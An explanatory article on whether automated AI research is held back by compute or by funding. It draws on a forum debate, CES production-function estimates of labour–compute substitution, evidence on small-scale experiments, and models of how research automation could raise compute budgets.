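# Does AI-driven research speed up spending on computing, and is funding or datacenter size the limit?

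## The dispute over what limits automated AI research

Research automation means AI systems doing the work of human AI researchers and engineers, such as writing training code, setting up experiments, reading the results and perhaps choosing what to try next. This work uses computing power, or compute, which people in the field measure in chips, arithmetic operations (FLOP) or dollars. Testing an idea for a better training method requires running it on chips. If AI systems multiply the supply of researchers but the supply of chips stays the same, progress may speed up far less than one would expect from the added researchers. Forecasters disagree about how much less, and about whether automated researchers could bring in the money for more chips.

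The question predates the AI systems that now make it pressing. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* draws on March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers, from a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, asked about a hypothetical future in which AI research was already fully automated. A short forum exchange in early 2025 set out the two main positions.

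### Ruthenis and Nesov

Thane Ruthenis, who writes on AI alignment, and Vladimir Nesov, who tracks AI hardware, both post on LessWrong, a discussion forum that many AI safety researchers read. Ruthenis made his case in the comments on Newman's essay *Are we on the brink of AGI?* (6 January 2025), which describes a slow and a fast path to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do nearly all economically useful work. On the fast path, progress comes largely from synthetic data and parallel experiments, so companies can put datacenters wherever they find electricity. Another commenter in the thread counted January 2027 as two years off, so the discussion dates from January 2025 or very soon after.

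That commenter had suggested that AI systems might soon do most of a research engineer's job at a company like OpenAI, which would raise productivity as much as if the human staff worked ten times faster. Ruthenis doubted this, arguing that experiments are held up by a shortage of chips, not programmers. He cited a remark by Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, that 95% of progress comes from being able to run big experiments quickly, though another reader pointed out that the remark dated from 2017. Ruthenis said the other scarce input was research taste, the ability to judge which modification is worth an expensive run. A wrong choice wastes the run, and he thought small experiments were a poor guide to large ones, which is disputed (see the next section).

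He also expected the labs' chips to be busy around the clock already. He cited the trouble OpenAI's Superalignment team, a safety group, had getting compute, but this is weak evidence because it may reflect the company's priorities as much as a shortage. His stronger argument was that an automated researcher is itself a program running on chips, so every copy takes capacity away from experiments. He also asked why such rich companies had not hired more engineers if engineering hours were holding them back. He guessed that the speed-up would be 2x at most.

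The other commenter fairly replied to the hiring argument that no lab can hire people who work almost for free, at ten times human speed, day and night. He also distinguished the productivity of research labour from the pace of research as a whole, which the discussion had blurred together. Ruthenis accepted the distinction but kept his figure. He thought that even the productivity of labour might only double, because a few senior researchers decide which directions to pursue, and faster engineering does not make them think faster.

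After another user reposted Ruthenis's comment, Nesov replied, disputing its assumption that the stock of chips is fixed but not addressing its point about taste. He wrote that ten times the compute might need ten times the funding, which AI able to automate AI research could secure. He argued that experiments below the frontier scale need time in many regular datacenters, not an unusually large one, which is slow to build. The largest clusters then held about 100,000 H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chip of the period, while there were millions worldwide. Nesov therefore considered the size of the largest site the wrong measure and concluded that "the constraint is funding".

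Ruthenis and Nesov were partly discussing different experiments. Ruthenis placed most of the value in full-scale runs, while Nesov's remedy explicitly covers smaller ones. If Ruthenis is right, a lab could rent every ordinary datacenter on the market and still learn rather little. Otherwise, he loses his strongest reason for treating compute as a fixed limit.

Since then, the premise that AI can do research engineering has gained ground, which has weakened the engineering half of Ruthenis's argument more than the half about taste. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, concluded from published papers and released products that the pieces are in place to automate the engineering side of AI development. He was more cautious about original ideas, which he expects only if scaling trends continue. Clark has a stake in the matter as a co-founder of Anthropic, but his division of the work is close to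 Ruthenis's own. A later entry in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, a running page of brief posts, still describes language models as inept at conceptually novel work, even after they contributed to a major result on the Navier–Stokes equations. It adds that they may improve if labs hire enough scientists to distil taste from, and that the supply of such data would set the pace.

### Chips, clusters and campuses

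An AI chip is a processor that performs many multiplications in parallel, which make up most of a neural network's computation. An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the precision commonly used in training, and draws about 700 watts. A server usually holds eight of them. A cluster is thousands of servers connected by a fast internal network so that they can work on one job together. A datacenter campus is a site with one or more buildings that share a power supply and hold one or more clusters.

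People in the industry often size these sites by electrical power. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 436*, notes that a large gas-fired power plant yields between 1 and 2 gigawatts. Clark mentioned this because Luma AI, a fairly obscure start-up that makes image and video models, had raised $900 million and was planning a 2-gigawatt cluster. The giant site of the 2025 exchange, with 100,000 H100s, would need about 150 megawatts including servers and cooling, less than a tenth of what Luma AI was planning by the end of that year.

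How a lab uses its chips matters as much as how many it has. In a final training run, the chips produce the numbers, called weights, that determine the behaviour of a model the company will release. All the chips work on one model and must exchange results after every step, often within seconds. This is the main reason labs have wanted so many chips in one place.

Labs run experiments to gain knowledge. A lab might train twenty small models with different settings, compare them, and discard them all. The runs can happen in parallel without exchanging data, and each needs only enough chips for its own model. Experiments are still expensive. Around April 2025, Nesov remarked in *All of Vladimir_Nesov's Comments + Replies* that OpenAI was losing money only if you counted its research, where the unusual item was the very expensive compute for experiments.

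Inference, which is the running of a finished model, also takes a lot of hardware, whether the model is serving a paying customer or working as an automated researcher. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, Nesov estimates that the largest models of late 2025 probably had several trillion parameters, and that serving them to users took at least high hundreds of megawatts of suitable systems. In a 2026 entry, he put the requirement for flagship models at gigawatt scale. An automated researcher therefore needs compute both to generate ideas and to test them.

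Running an automated researcher takes compute away from experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* concludes that if experiment compute is the bottleneck, and the automated researcher's ideas are no better than those of the best human, a lab should run zero copies of it. The article's very rough guess is that labs use 60% of their compute to serve customers and 30% for training, which leaves 10% for experiments.

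The commenter who had argued with Ruthenis estimated that fifty copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each active a quarter of the time, would have cost about $400,000 a year. Giving one researcher 2,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour costs about $35 million a year. On those figures, the fifty copies cost little more than 1% of what a single well-equipped researcher spends on experiments. Another participant calculated that spending only a further $400,000 on experiments would give each copy roughly one H100 to use while it waits, which is very little computing power for research.

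These are early-2025 prices for a model that has long been outdated, and agents that think for longer on larger models cost more. Even so, the arithmetic weakens the zero-copies rule. An AI engineer that cut the compute each experiment needs by 2% would pay for itself, even if it had no original ideas. The bigger expense is the compute for all the experiments these AI researchers would run.

### What it means for a constraint to bind

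A binding constraint is the input that would raise progress most if increased, while more of the other inputs would add little. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers and 50,000 chips set aside for experiments, and each experiment takes one researcher a week to prepare and uses 1,000 chips for a week.

| Situation | Experiments staff can prepare per week | Experiments chips can run per week | Completed per week |
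|---|---|---|---|
| 100 researchers, 50,000 chips | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 1,000 researchers, 50,000 chips | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |
| 1,000 researchers, mostly AI systems occupying 5,000 of the chips | 1,000 | 45 | 45 |
| 100 researchers, 100,000 chips | 100 | 100 | 100 |

At the start, the number of chips limits research output. Increasing the staff tenfold doesn't raise output, and lowers it if the new staff are AIs running on the lab's own chips. Doubling the chips doubles output. At that point staff and chips are both fully used, so any chips added without more staff would sit idle.

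A lab can be short of chips because it lacks money or because there are none left to rent. At $2 per chip-hour, renting the extra 50,000 chips costs $16.8 million a week, or close to $870 million a year. If a cloud company has them available, the lab's limit is money. If other customers hold every chip until a new datacenter opens in two years, the lab would still complete only 50 experiments a week even with a billion dollars in the bank. Ruthenis argues only that chips are the limit, while Nesov traces the limit to money, which assumes that chips are available to rent.

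Real research is more flexible than the table suggests. Good engineers can redesign an experiment to need half the chips, so labour can partly substitute for compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* models this substitution with compute held fixed. Under one assumption about how easily labour replaces compute, research could reach at most about 30 times its present pace, however many researchers are added and however clever they are. That ceiling is far above Ruthenis's factor of two, although both estimates assume that compute is scarce. The next section explains where such numbers come from.

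Researcher time can also limit AI research. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares two imaginary companies. NormalCorp has 4,000 researchers and engineers, 10 million H100s and one year. SlowCorp has 800 people, 500 million H100s and one week. Each gets about 10 million chip-years of compute, but SlowCorp gets roughly 250 times less working time from its staff. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would achieve much less must accept that researcher time matters even when compute is equal, and would then find it hard to deny that NormalCorp would gain from faster researchers. The comparison relies on intuition and does not fully isolate the effect of researcher time, because SlowCorp also cannot run any experiment that lasts longer than a week, which would handicap it however many staff it had.

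### Three claims in one reply

Nesov makes several claims in the space of three sentences, and they can be true or false separately.

1. Research automation raises budgets. AI that can do AI research would earn or attract enough money to pay for much more compute.
2. Experiments can be spread over many sites. Most useful research runs fit into ordinary datacenters, so a lab does not have to wait for a giant campus.
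3. Funding, and not the size of the largest site, is therefore the limit on experiments.

If budgets rise sharply but the experiments that matter are nearly as large as final training runs, datacenter size would again be the limit, and more money would help only as fast as builders could turn it into a site. Funding would be the limit, as Nesov says, if experiments can be spread across sites but automated research doesn't persuade investors to spend more. Later sections test each step of the argument.

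The "therefore" in the third claim is also unjustified. Even if site size isn't the limit, the limit could be chip factories, memory makers or power grids rather than funding. The millions of H100s that Nesov counted all had owners, and presumably users. A single lab with new funding could outbid some of those users and have its chips within weeks. But if every frontier lab (the few companies that train the most capable models) got new funding at the same time, they would mostly bid against one another for the same chips, and the price would rise well before the number of chips did.

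## What automated researchers gain from more compute

Economists have a standard formula for inputs that can partly replace each other, as research labour and compute can. Much of the dispute about compute bottlenecks since 2025 has been about the value of one number in that formula.

### The production function

A production function gives the output that a firm gets from its inputs. Both sides of this debate use one with a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES for short:

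Y = [aL<sup>r</sup> + (1 − a)K<sup>r</sup>]<sup>1/r</sup>

Here L is research labour, whether human or automated, and K is experiment compute. Y is the pace of algorithmic progress, meaning how fast a lab cuts the compute it needs to reach a given level of capability. All three start at 1, so Y = 3 means three times today's pace. The weight a is the importance of labour relative to compute. Forethought sets it at 0.5, so that the same small percentage increase in either input helps equally today.

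The number r measures how easily labour and compute replace each other. At r = 1 they are perfect substitutes, so a lab can always swap one for the other at the same rate. At r = 0 each addition of labour helps less than the last, but the total gain has no limit. Below 0 they are complements, and if compute is fixed, the pace of research has an upper limit however much labour the lab adds. Economists often use the elasticity of substitution instead, σ = 1/(1 − r), which is below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes.

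Suppose a is 0.5, r is −0.2, and automation multiplies research labour by ten while the lab keeps the same chips. The labour term, 10<sup>−0.2</sup>, is about 0.63. Its average with 1, the term for unchanged compute, is about 0.82, and raising that to the power of −5 gives 2.8, so ten times the labour yields less than three times the pace of progress. With unlimited labour and the same chips, the labour term shrinks to zero and the pace can reach at most 0.5<sup>−5</sup>, or 32 times today's. If the lab triples its compute while multiplying labour by ten, the pace rises to 5.3 times today's.

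The pace approaches its cap slowly as labour increases. With 100 times the labour, the pace is 6 times as fast, with 1,000 times it is 10 times as fast, and with 100,000 times it is only 20 times as fast.

The extra output from one more unit of compute is proportional to (Y/K)<sup>1−r</sup>, so the tenfold rise in labour, with K unchanged, multiplies that extra output by about 3.4. The table repeats this calculation for other values of r, always with a = 0.5.

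| r | σ | Pace with 10x labour | Cap with unlimited labour | Value of one more unit of compute after 10x labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8x | 2x | 3.3x |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4x | 5.7x | 3.5x |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8x | 32x | 3.4x |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2x | none | 3.2x |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3x | none | 2.1x |
| 1 | infinite | 5.5x | none | 1.0x |

Unless the inputs are perfect substitutes, more labour makes every chip more useful, even at r = 0.5, where labour replaces compute fairly easily. With ten times as many people or programs proposing and checking experiments, a lab can choose a better one to run on the next free chip. At r = −0.2, the same tenfold increase cuts the extra output from one more unit of labour to about a fifth of its former level. A lab that had balanced its budget before automation would want to spend its next dollar on chips. If the most it would pay before was $2 per chip-hour,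 and it still puts the same value on each unit of progress, it would now pay up to about $6.80.

This supports part of Nesov's reply to Ruthenis. A shortage of compute slows an automated lab, but it also gives the lab a reason to buy more.

### An estimate from four AI firms

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from AI companies' past spending. They collected 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each observation, they estimated headcount, average pay, research compute and the rental price of chips per operation.

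The method assumes that firms try to keep their costs down, so a lab uses more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to staff. The parameter σ measures how strongly the lab responds. If σ is 2, a 1% rise in pay relative to the price of compute leads to 2% more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ as the slope from a regression of compute per employee on that relative price, both in logarithms.

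In the baseline model, the estimate of σ is 2.58, well within the range for substitutes. Labs spent a growing share of their budgets on compute even as it became far cheaper relative to pay, which cost-conscious firms do only when they can replace the more expensive input with the cheaper one. Allowing for noise in the data, the standard error is 0.66, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 3.9.

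Their second model counts experiments instead of operations. As models grow, experiments may have to grow with them to be informative about the frontier, so the model divides research compute by the compute of a frontier training run. The price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than researchers' pay, yet labs devoted a growing share of their spending to experiments, as firms do when they cannot easily replace an input. The estimate of σ was −0.10, with an interval of roughly −0.9 to 0.7. The model does not allow a negative σ, so the estimate is best read as near 0, which would mean that extra researchers add almost nothing unless the lab can also run more near-frontier experiments.

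The two intervals do not overlap, so the choice of model matters more here than the noise in the data. Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which model is right, but they point out that if raw compute were the correct input, adding the size of training runs to the regression should not have changed the result.

However, the second estimate has a serious weakness. Labs rarely publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every firm and year. As they acknowledge, this makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by construction in the second model. It also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, which helps explain why the model fits 98% of the variation. If the true ratio stayed the same over time, using the wrong value would not affect the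 estimate, but if it changed, the estimate could be badly wrong. Even the 2024 figure is in doubt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, and final training runs only 10%.

The baseline estimate is also sensitive to the choice of method and data. When Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of compute, σ fell to 0.89, which is slightly on the complements side of 1 but statistically indistinguishable from it, although they describe the result as qualitatively similar. Using only data from 2020 onwards gave 1.49, with a standard error of about 0.67. They also warn that their headcounts include staff who do no research, that much of the pay data comes from job adverts and salary websites, and that the model treats all labour as alike.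 Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings inconclusive. They propose that labs give teams randomised amounts of labour and compute and measure the results, or at least ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers or twice the chips.

The two estimates of σ differ enormously on what labour can achieve alone, but under both, automating a lab increases its demand for chips. Tenfold labour multiplies the value of an extra unit of compute by 1.8 at σ = 2.58 and by 2 as σ approaches 0, with a peak of about 3.5 in between.

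### How low is the cap?

If labour and compute are complements, the cap determines how soon a chip shortage would hold back an automated lab. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI trends, took a σ of 0.7 from US manufacturing, which implies a cap of about six times today's pace. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's note on the subject, reports economic estimates of r between −1.2 and −0.15, which imply caps of roughly 2 to 100 times today's pace. Ruthenis's guess of 2x at most corresponds to an r of about −1. Davidson thinks the cap for AI research is higher than most of these estimates, or at least so distant that labs would make a lot of progress before noticing it.

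He argues in part that the borrowed numbers are poor evidence. In the studies behind them, the ratio of labour to capital often changes by only about a factor of two, while automation could change it by a factor of thousands. That is a good reason to distrust any particular cap, but it does not show that the cap is high. He also notes that estimates of r over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around an abundant input. He suggests that fast AI researchers could reorganise in days or weeks. That seems optimistic, since a lab would also have to test new ways of doing research, and those tests may need chips.

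Davidson also points out that the industrial estimates come from firms with more workers, whereas AI researchers could also become smarter and faster. He cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers to compare a lab where everyone is as good as the median employee with one where everyone is as good as the top employee. Their median guess was that the second lab would progress six times faster. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but the improvement they describe doesn't require more chips.

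Another objection is that labs need experiments, and compute is only a way to run them. An algorithm that is twice as efficient lets a lab run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability on the same chips. But if experiments have to keep up with the frontier, as in Whitfill and Wu's second model, the frontier run benefits from the same efficiency gain, and the number of near-frontier experiments does not change. Davidson answers that the world's capacity for near-frontier experiments has shrunk over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the stock of chips, but algorithmic progress did not slow down. His answer is strong only if algorithmic progress is independent of the growth of compute, and there is now some evidence that it is not (see below). A lab could also stop enlarging its models for a while, so that its experiments stayed close in size to the model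 it wanted to improve.

Davidson gives most weight to the fact that AI can improve in several ways, such as through better software around a model or better training data. A lab with abundant labour can choose whichever needs the least compute. Cunningham and colleagues caution that if training a model involves two necessary processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI researchers make one of them need almost none, the total only halves. Progress would speed up briefly, then stall until they could improve the other process too.

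Davidson settles on an r between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10–40% chance that AI could raise effective training compute (physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) a hundred-thousandfold within a year on fixed hardware. He says the exact value of r within this range makes little difference in the early stages. This somewhat understates the difference, because with a thousand times the labour the formula gives 10x at r = −0.2 and 32x at r = 0.

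### A company with many researchers and few chips

The comparison of SlowCorp and NormalCorp includes a third imaginary company, AutomatedCorp. It has 200,000 researchers, all at the level of the world's best hundred, and 50 years to work, but only 200,000 H100s, which gives it the same 10 million chip-years as NormalCorp. Comparing AutomatedCorp with NormalCorp therefore shows what a lab might gain if AI made its researchers better, 50 times more numerous and 50 times faster, without adding chips. The guess given with the comparison, which extends the argument from SlowCorp, was a gain of about 20x.

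Counting only the number of researchers and their speed, AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times NormalCorp's labour. The formula converts this into a 12x gain at r = −0.2 and a 5x gain at r = −0.4. Researchers in large teams also duplicate each other's work. If 50 times as many researchers do only about five times as much useful work, the 12x gain falls to between 7x and 8x.

The three companies also reveal a problem with the formula, which always sets the starting point to 1 and assumes that labour and compute are in balance there. If NormalCorp is the starting point and r is −0.2, SlowCorp, with 1/250 of the labour, progresses 33 times more slowly. But if SlowCorp is the starting point, NormalCorp progresses less than eight times faster, which contradicts the first result. A company of very slow thinkers could use the same formula to conclude, wrongly, that staff who worked at human speed would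 hardly help.

One reply is that today's labs are close to a balance between labour and compute, since they pay researchers very high salaries and those researchers still ask for more chips. SlowCorp, with 625,000 H100s per researcher, could hardly use another chip. This is a reasonable defence of setting a at 0.5, but it provides little evidence about r, because a lab can be in balance today whether the gains from more labour diminish gradually or steeply.

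Another objection is that SlowCorp seems hopeless partly because current research methods suit the current mix of staff and chips. Labs that had always had few people and vast compute would have automated their searches long ago. By the same reasoning, a lab that suddenly acquired thousands of AI researchers should use them badly at first, and its early results would make compute look like a tighter limit than it later proved to be.

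### Do small experiments predict large ones?

Much of the argument so far depends on how much a lab can learn from a small AI model. Whitfill and Wu include this in their second model as a multiplier. If a lab can predict frontier results from runs a thousandth of the size, it can do 1,000 useful experiments with the compute needed for one frontier run. A constant multiplier has no effect on σ, but automated researchers that kept getting better at such predictions would raise the multiplier, and so would replace chips with labour.

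Labs already use small training runs to make decisions about large models, such as which mix of training data to use. *Signal and Noise* (2025) calls these runs ubiquitous in language-model development but says their results are not always reliable. On some benchmarks, models score no better than chance until they have had a lot of training, so a small model cannot show whether a change helps. Sceptics also say that tricks that work on small models often fail on large ones.

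*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines where past gains came from. An earlier study had estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues took a small transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models), removed well-known improvements, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. They also compared it with an LSTM, the standard design before transformers. All the changes together cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying their separate effects gives 21.7, so the improvements overlap. Even with published estimates for changes the team did not test, the total gain at small scale was under 100x.

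They then trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes, none larger than 29 million parameters, and compared how quickly each design improved with compute. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8x at a modest level of performance to 29x at a better one and, by extrapolation, 352x at the training budgets of 2023. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data added another 3.7x. Together with the smaller improvements, these gains multiply to about 3,360x. The transformer and the new rule, whose benefits both depend on scale, account for 88% of that total when measured logarithmically.

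This evidence supports the sceptics less than it first appears to. Most of the small improvements were worth about the same at every model size the team tried. Testing at only one small size would have undervalued the most important change, the move from LSTMs to transformers. It would have shown a useful gain but not how large the gain would become. A lab that compared several sizes could have seen the gap widening, as Gundlach and colleagues did with models that cost very little to train. The rule for dividing compute is a clearer case of small-scale results failing at larger scale. The earlier rule was wrong partly because it came from small models, and labs that followed it trained their large models on too little data.

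The findings weaken Davidson's argument from history. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that algorithms seemed to improve steadily because training budgets grew by about 4x a year, and the transformer's advantage grew with each increase. If so, progress continued despite the shortage of near-frontier experiments because labs kept buying compute for training. An automated lab with a fixed stock of chips would not have that source of progress.

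The 352x figure should be treated with some caution, since it extends a trend from tiny models across several powers of ten. The team also concedes that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. That possibility is worth taking seriously, because Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that small experiments have a bad reputation mainly because researchers tune them badly. Every training run depends on settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the model's weights move at each step. They found that small models are much more sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of random settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

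When Lourie and colleagues tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they found no trend they could extend to larger models. With 64, a trend appeared but was imprecise, and it took 256 to get an accurate one. They then applied the approach to the old question of where in a transformer to place the layers that keep its internal values in a stable range. Their small runs pointed to the arrangement that the field had taken years to settle on.

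The smallest of these models train in under an hour on a single chip, so at $2 per chip-hour a search over 256 combinations costs about $500. Few researchers search so widely, but automated ones could do this repetitive work cheaply, which is a concrete way for labour to replace compute. However, the largest model in the study had 268 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a frontier model's size. Lourie and colleagues found that small errors build up during extrapolation, and they recommend small runs more for understanding trends than for predicting exact results. They left out research on training data, which probably needs different methods. It is also hard to see how a lab could have developed reasoning models by experimenting on models too weak to reason.

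Many estimates of algorithmic progress don't address whether the savings from better algorithms depend on the size of the training run. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models on a common scale of capability, assumes in its main method that better algorithms save the same proportion of compute in small and large runs, and leaves the alternative for future work. Cunningham and colleagues show why this matters with an extreme case in which a model's capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms then help only until A reaches T. Beyond that point, even excellent algorithms invented by automated researchers would not benefit the lab until it had more chips for training.

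They also offer a more hopeful explanation of the historical pattern, which is that labs may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were scaling up and had no reason to look for others. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips might look for methods that suit small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. In that case, estimates based on the past would overstate how much extra compute automated researchers need.

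### The compute that automated researchers use themselves

The calculations so far leave out the compute that the extra labour uses. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the number of AI researchers equals the compute available for running them, multiplied by algorithmic efficiency and divided by the compute one copy needs. Better algorithms therefore let a lab run more copies on the same chips. But a chip that is running AI researchers can't be used for experiments, as Ruthenis pointed out.

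The CES formula gives a rough estimate of how much experiment compute a lab could give up to run AI researchers. If r is again −0.2 and AI supplies ten times the labour, giving up a tenth of that compute lowers the pace of research from 2.8x to 2.6x, and giving up half still leaves it at 1.8x. The lab would lose the whole speedup only if it gave up almost four-fifths, or a little under half with r at −1. Inference Magazine's rule that a lab short of compute should run no copies fits only the limiting case in which labour cannot replace compute.

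OpenAI appears to find it worthwhile to use research compute to run coding models. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of research compute going to internal coding inference, which means running models that write code for the company itself, had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share cannot exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. The current share could be anything from a tiny fraction to most of the total, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data that would settle it.

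Adding more AI labour may also stop helping quite early. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, tested whether AI agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as fast as possible. From interviews with contributors, METR estimated that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending on the agents and their experiments. This result comes from a single run in mid-2026, and better models could change it quickly. While it holds, a lab that pays for ten times as many agents does not get ten times the research labour, so it has less reason to pay more for its next chip.

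## How research automation could raise compute budgets

An automated lab would value extra chips more than labs do now, but the money for them would still have to come from customers, investors or elsewhere in the lab's own budget. Nesov assumed that AI able to do AI research could secure the funding.

### Where the money would come from

Automated researchers could help a lab build a better model. Customers would then pay more to use it, and the lab could spend the extra revenue on chips for the next model. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calls this the compute feedback loop. It puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August. Customers pay for better models, but these figures don't measure how much of the improvement came from automated research.

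Cunningham and colleagues note that labs fund most of their spending with outside investment rather than current revenue. A lab that convinces investors that its research is speeding up could therefore raise money to buy chips before it has anything new to sell. Relying on investors also gives a lab a reason to use its chips for research that will look impressive in a year, even if serving more customers would earn more today.

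Anthropic has made research automation part of its case to investors. In October 2026 it published its prospectus, the document a US company must file before selling shares to the public. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the core of the company's business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Mowshowitz calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it.

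Investors have thus supplied money much faster than Anthropic has spent it. But Anthropic's revenue had also grown about fourteenfold in a year, so it is hard to say how much of what investors paid was for the prospect of automated research. Cunningham and colleagues would like to see credible estimates of how a lab's cost of raising money changes as its models improve.

A lab can also move money within its budget. Research agents can use a lot of chips, as OpenAI's growing use of research compute for internal coding suggests, but this demand doesn't bring in new money. One estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If compute is most of the rest, a lab that dismissed every researcher and spent the savings on chips would increase its compute budget by only about half, while Nesov was discussing ten times the funding.

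Finally, better algorithms make each dollar of compute more productive. People have disagreed since early 2025 about whether this leads labs to spend more or less on compute.

### Why efficiency could increase spending

DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute used for comparable models, and V3 matched or beat Meta's much more expensive Llama 3 405B. Many commentators concluded that labs would soon need fewer chips. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replied by citing the Jevons paradox, named after a Victorian economist who observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

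In an essay a few weeks later, Epoch AI agreed with Nadella's conclusion but rejected the analogy. Most studies of modern energy markets find that greater efficiency lowers total energy use, because the extra demand it creates offsets only part of the saving. Greater efficiency has often increased water use, but more efficient cars mostly just save fuel, and no economic law determines which will happen in the market for AI.

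Epoch AI argues that the effect on spending depends on how easily AI can replace other things people buy, including human work. This is another elasticity of substitution, this time between AI and the rest of the economy. Suppose better algorithms halve the cost of a given amount of AI work. If the elasticity is 2, buyers use four times as much AI relative to everything else, so relative spending on it doubles. If the elasticity is 0.5, they use only about 40% more, and relative spending falls by almost 30%.

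As computation got cheaper, US spending on computers first rose and later fell as a share of GDP. The inflation-adjusted cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000, but that share then declined. Epoch AI suggests that this happened because the market became saturated, since someone who already has a good phone gains little from a second one.

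AI spending has so far followed the earlier pattern. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance in a language model's initial training fell about threefold each year, while spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold over the deep-learning era. According to Epoch AI, better algorithms encourage spending in two ways. They make a large training run more rewarding, because the same chips produce a more capable model. They also make AI cheaper to use, so businesses buy more of it where it can replace other inputs such as labour.

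This evidence refutes the claim that efficiency always reduces spending on compute, but it doesn't show that efficiency caused the increase, because investors might have spent just as much if algorithms had improved more slowly. Epoch AI accepts that spending could level off again if AI stays close to a finished product, but expects otherwise because AI might eventually replace workers across the economy. US labour income is about 60% of GDP, compared with about 0.6% for all computing hardware, so spending on compute could grow a hundredfold before it matched current labour income.

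The effect on budgets also depends on the kind of efficiency that automated researchers find. DeepSeek's design changes in V3 should still help at the largest scales, which gives labs a reason to plan bigger runs. Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, mostly makes existing abilities cheaper. If automated researchers mainly produced savings like these, budgets would grow only if lower prices led customers to use AI for much more work.

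### The economic feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues combine the technical and financial effects in a model of AI progress. They ask when progress would accelerate on its own, with algorithms improving ever faster even if inputs from outside the loop, such as the number of human researchers, did not increase.

The model uses elasticities, each of which gives the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. So ε<sub>Y,C</sub> is the percentage rise in money, Y, when AI capability, C, rises by 1%. A is the efficiency of the algorithms, and Ȧ is the speed at which it improves. T is training compute, D is data, E is experiment compute, and K is the compute that runs research agents. (Y and K had other meanings in the earlier formula.) AI progress accelerates by itself if these three terms add up to more than 1:

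| Loop | Term | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Core loop | ε<sub>Ȧ,C</sub> ε<sub>C,A</sub> / (1 − ε<sub>Ȧ,A</sub>) | Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further improvements faster |
| Money for training | ε<sub>Y,C</sub> (ε<sub>C,T</sub> + ε<sub>C,D</sub>) | More capable AI brings in money, which buys training compute and data, which make AI more capable |
| Money for research | ε<sub>Y,C</sub> ε<sub>C,A</sub> (ε<sub>Ȧ,E</sub> + ε<sub>Ȧ,K</sub>) / (1 − ε<sub>Ȧ,A</sub>) | More capable AI brings in money, which buys compute for experiments and research agents, which find better algorithms |

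The denominator, 1 − ε<sub>Ȧ,A</sub>, accounts for how past discoveries affect the next one. If improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better, the denominator grows and the loop weakens. Data belongs in the second term because a lab with more money can buy more of it.

The two financial terms are based on the assumption that a 1% increase in output, Y, makes the lab add capital (compute and data) 1% faster. A lab could spend only a small share of its revenue on compute and still satisfy this assumption, as long as that share stayed constant.

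Y can stand for a country's GDP, a single company's revenue, or a lab's total budget, including money from investors. For GDP, ε<sub>Y,C</sub> seems to be tiny so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over three years. The elasticity is much larger for a lab, which can buy more chips long before AI changes the whole economy.

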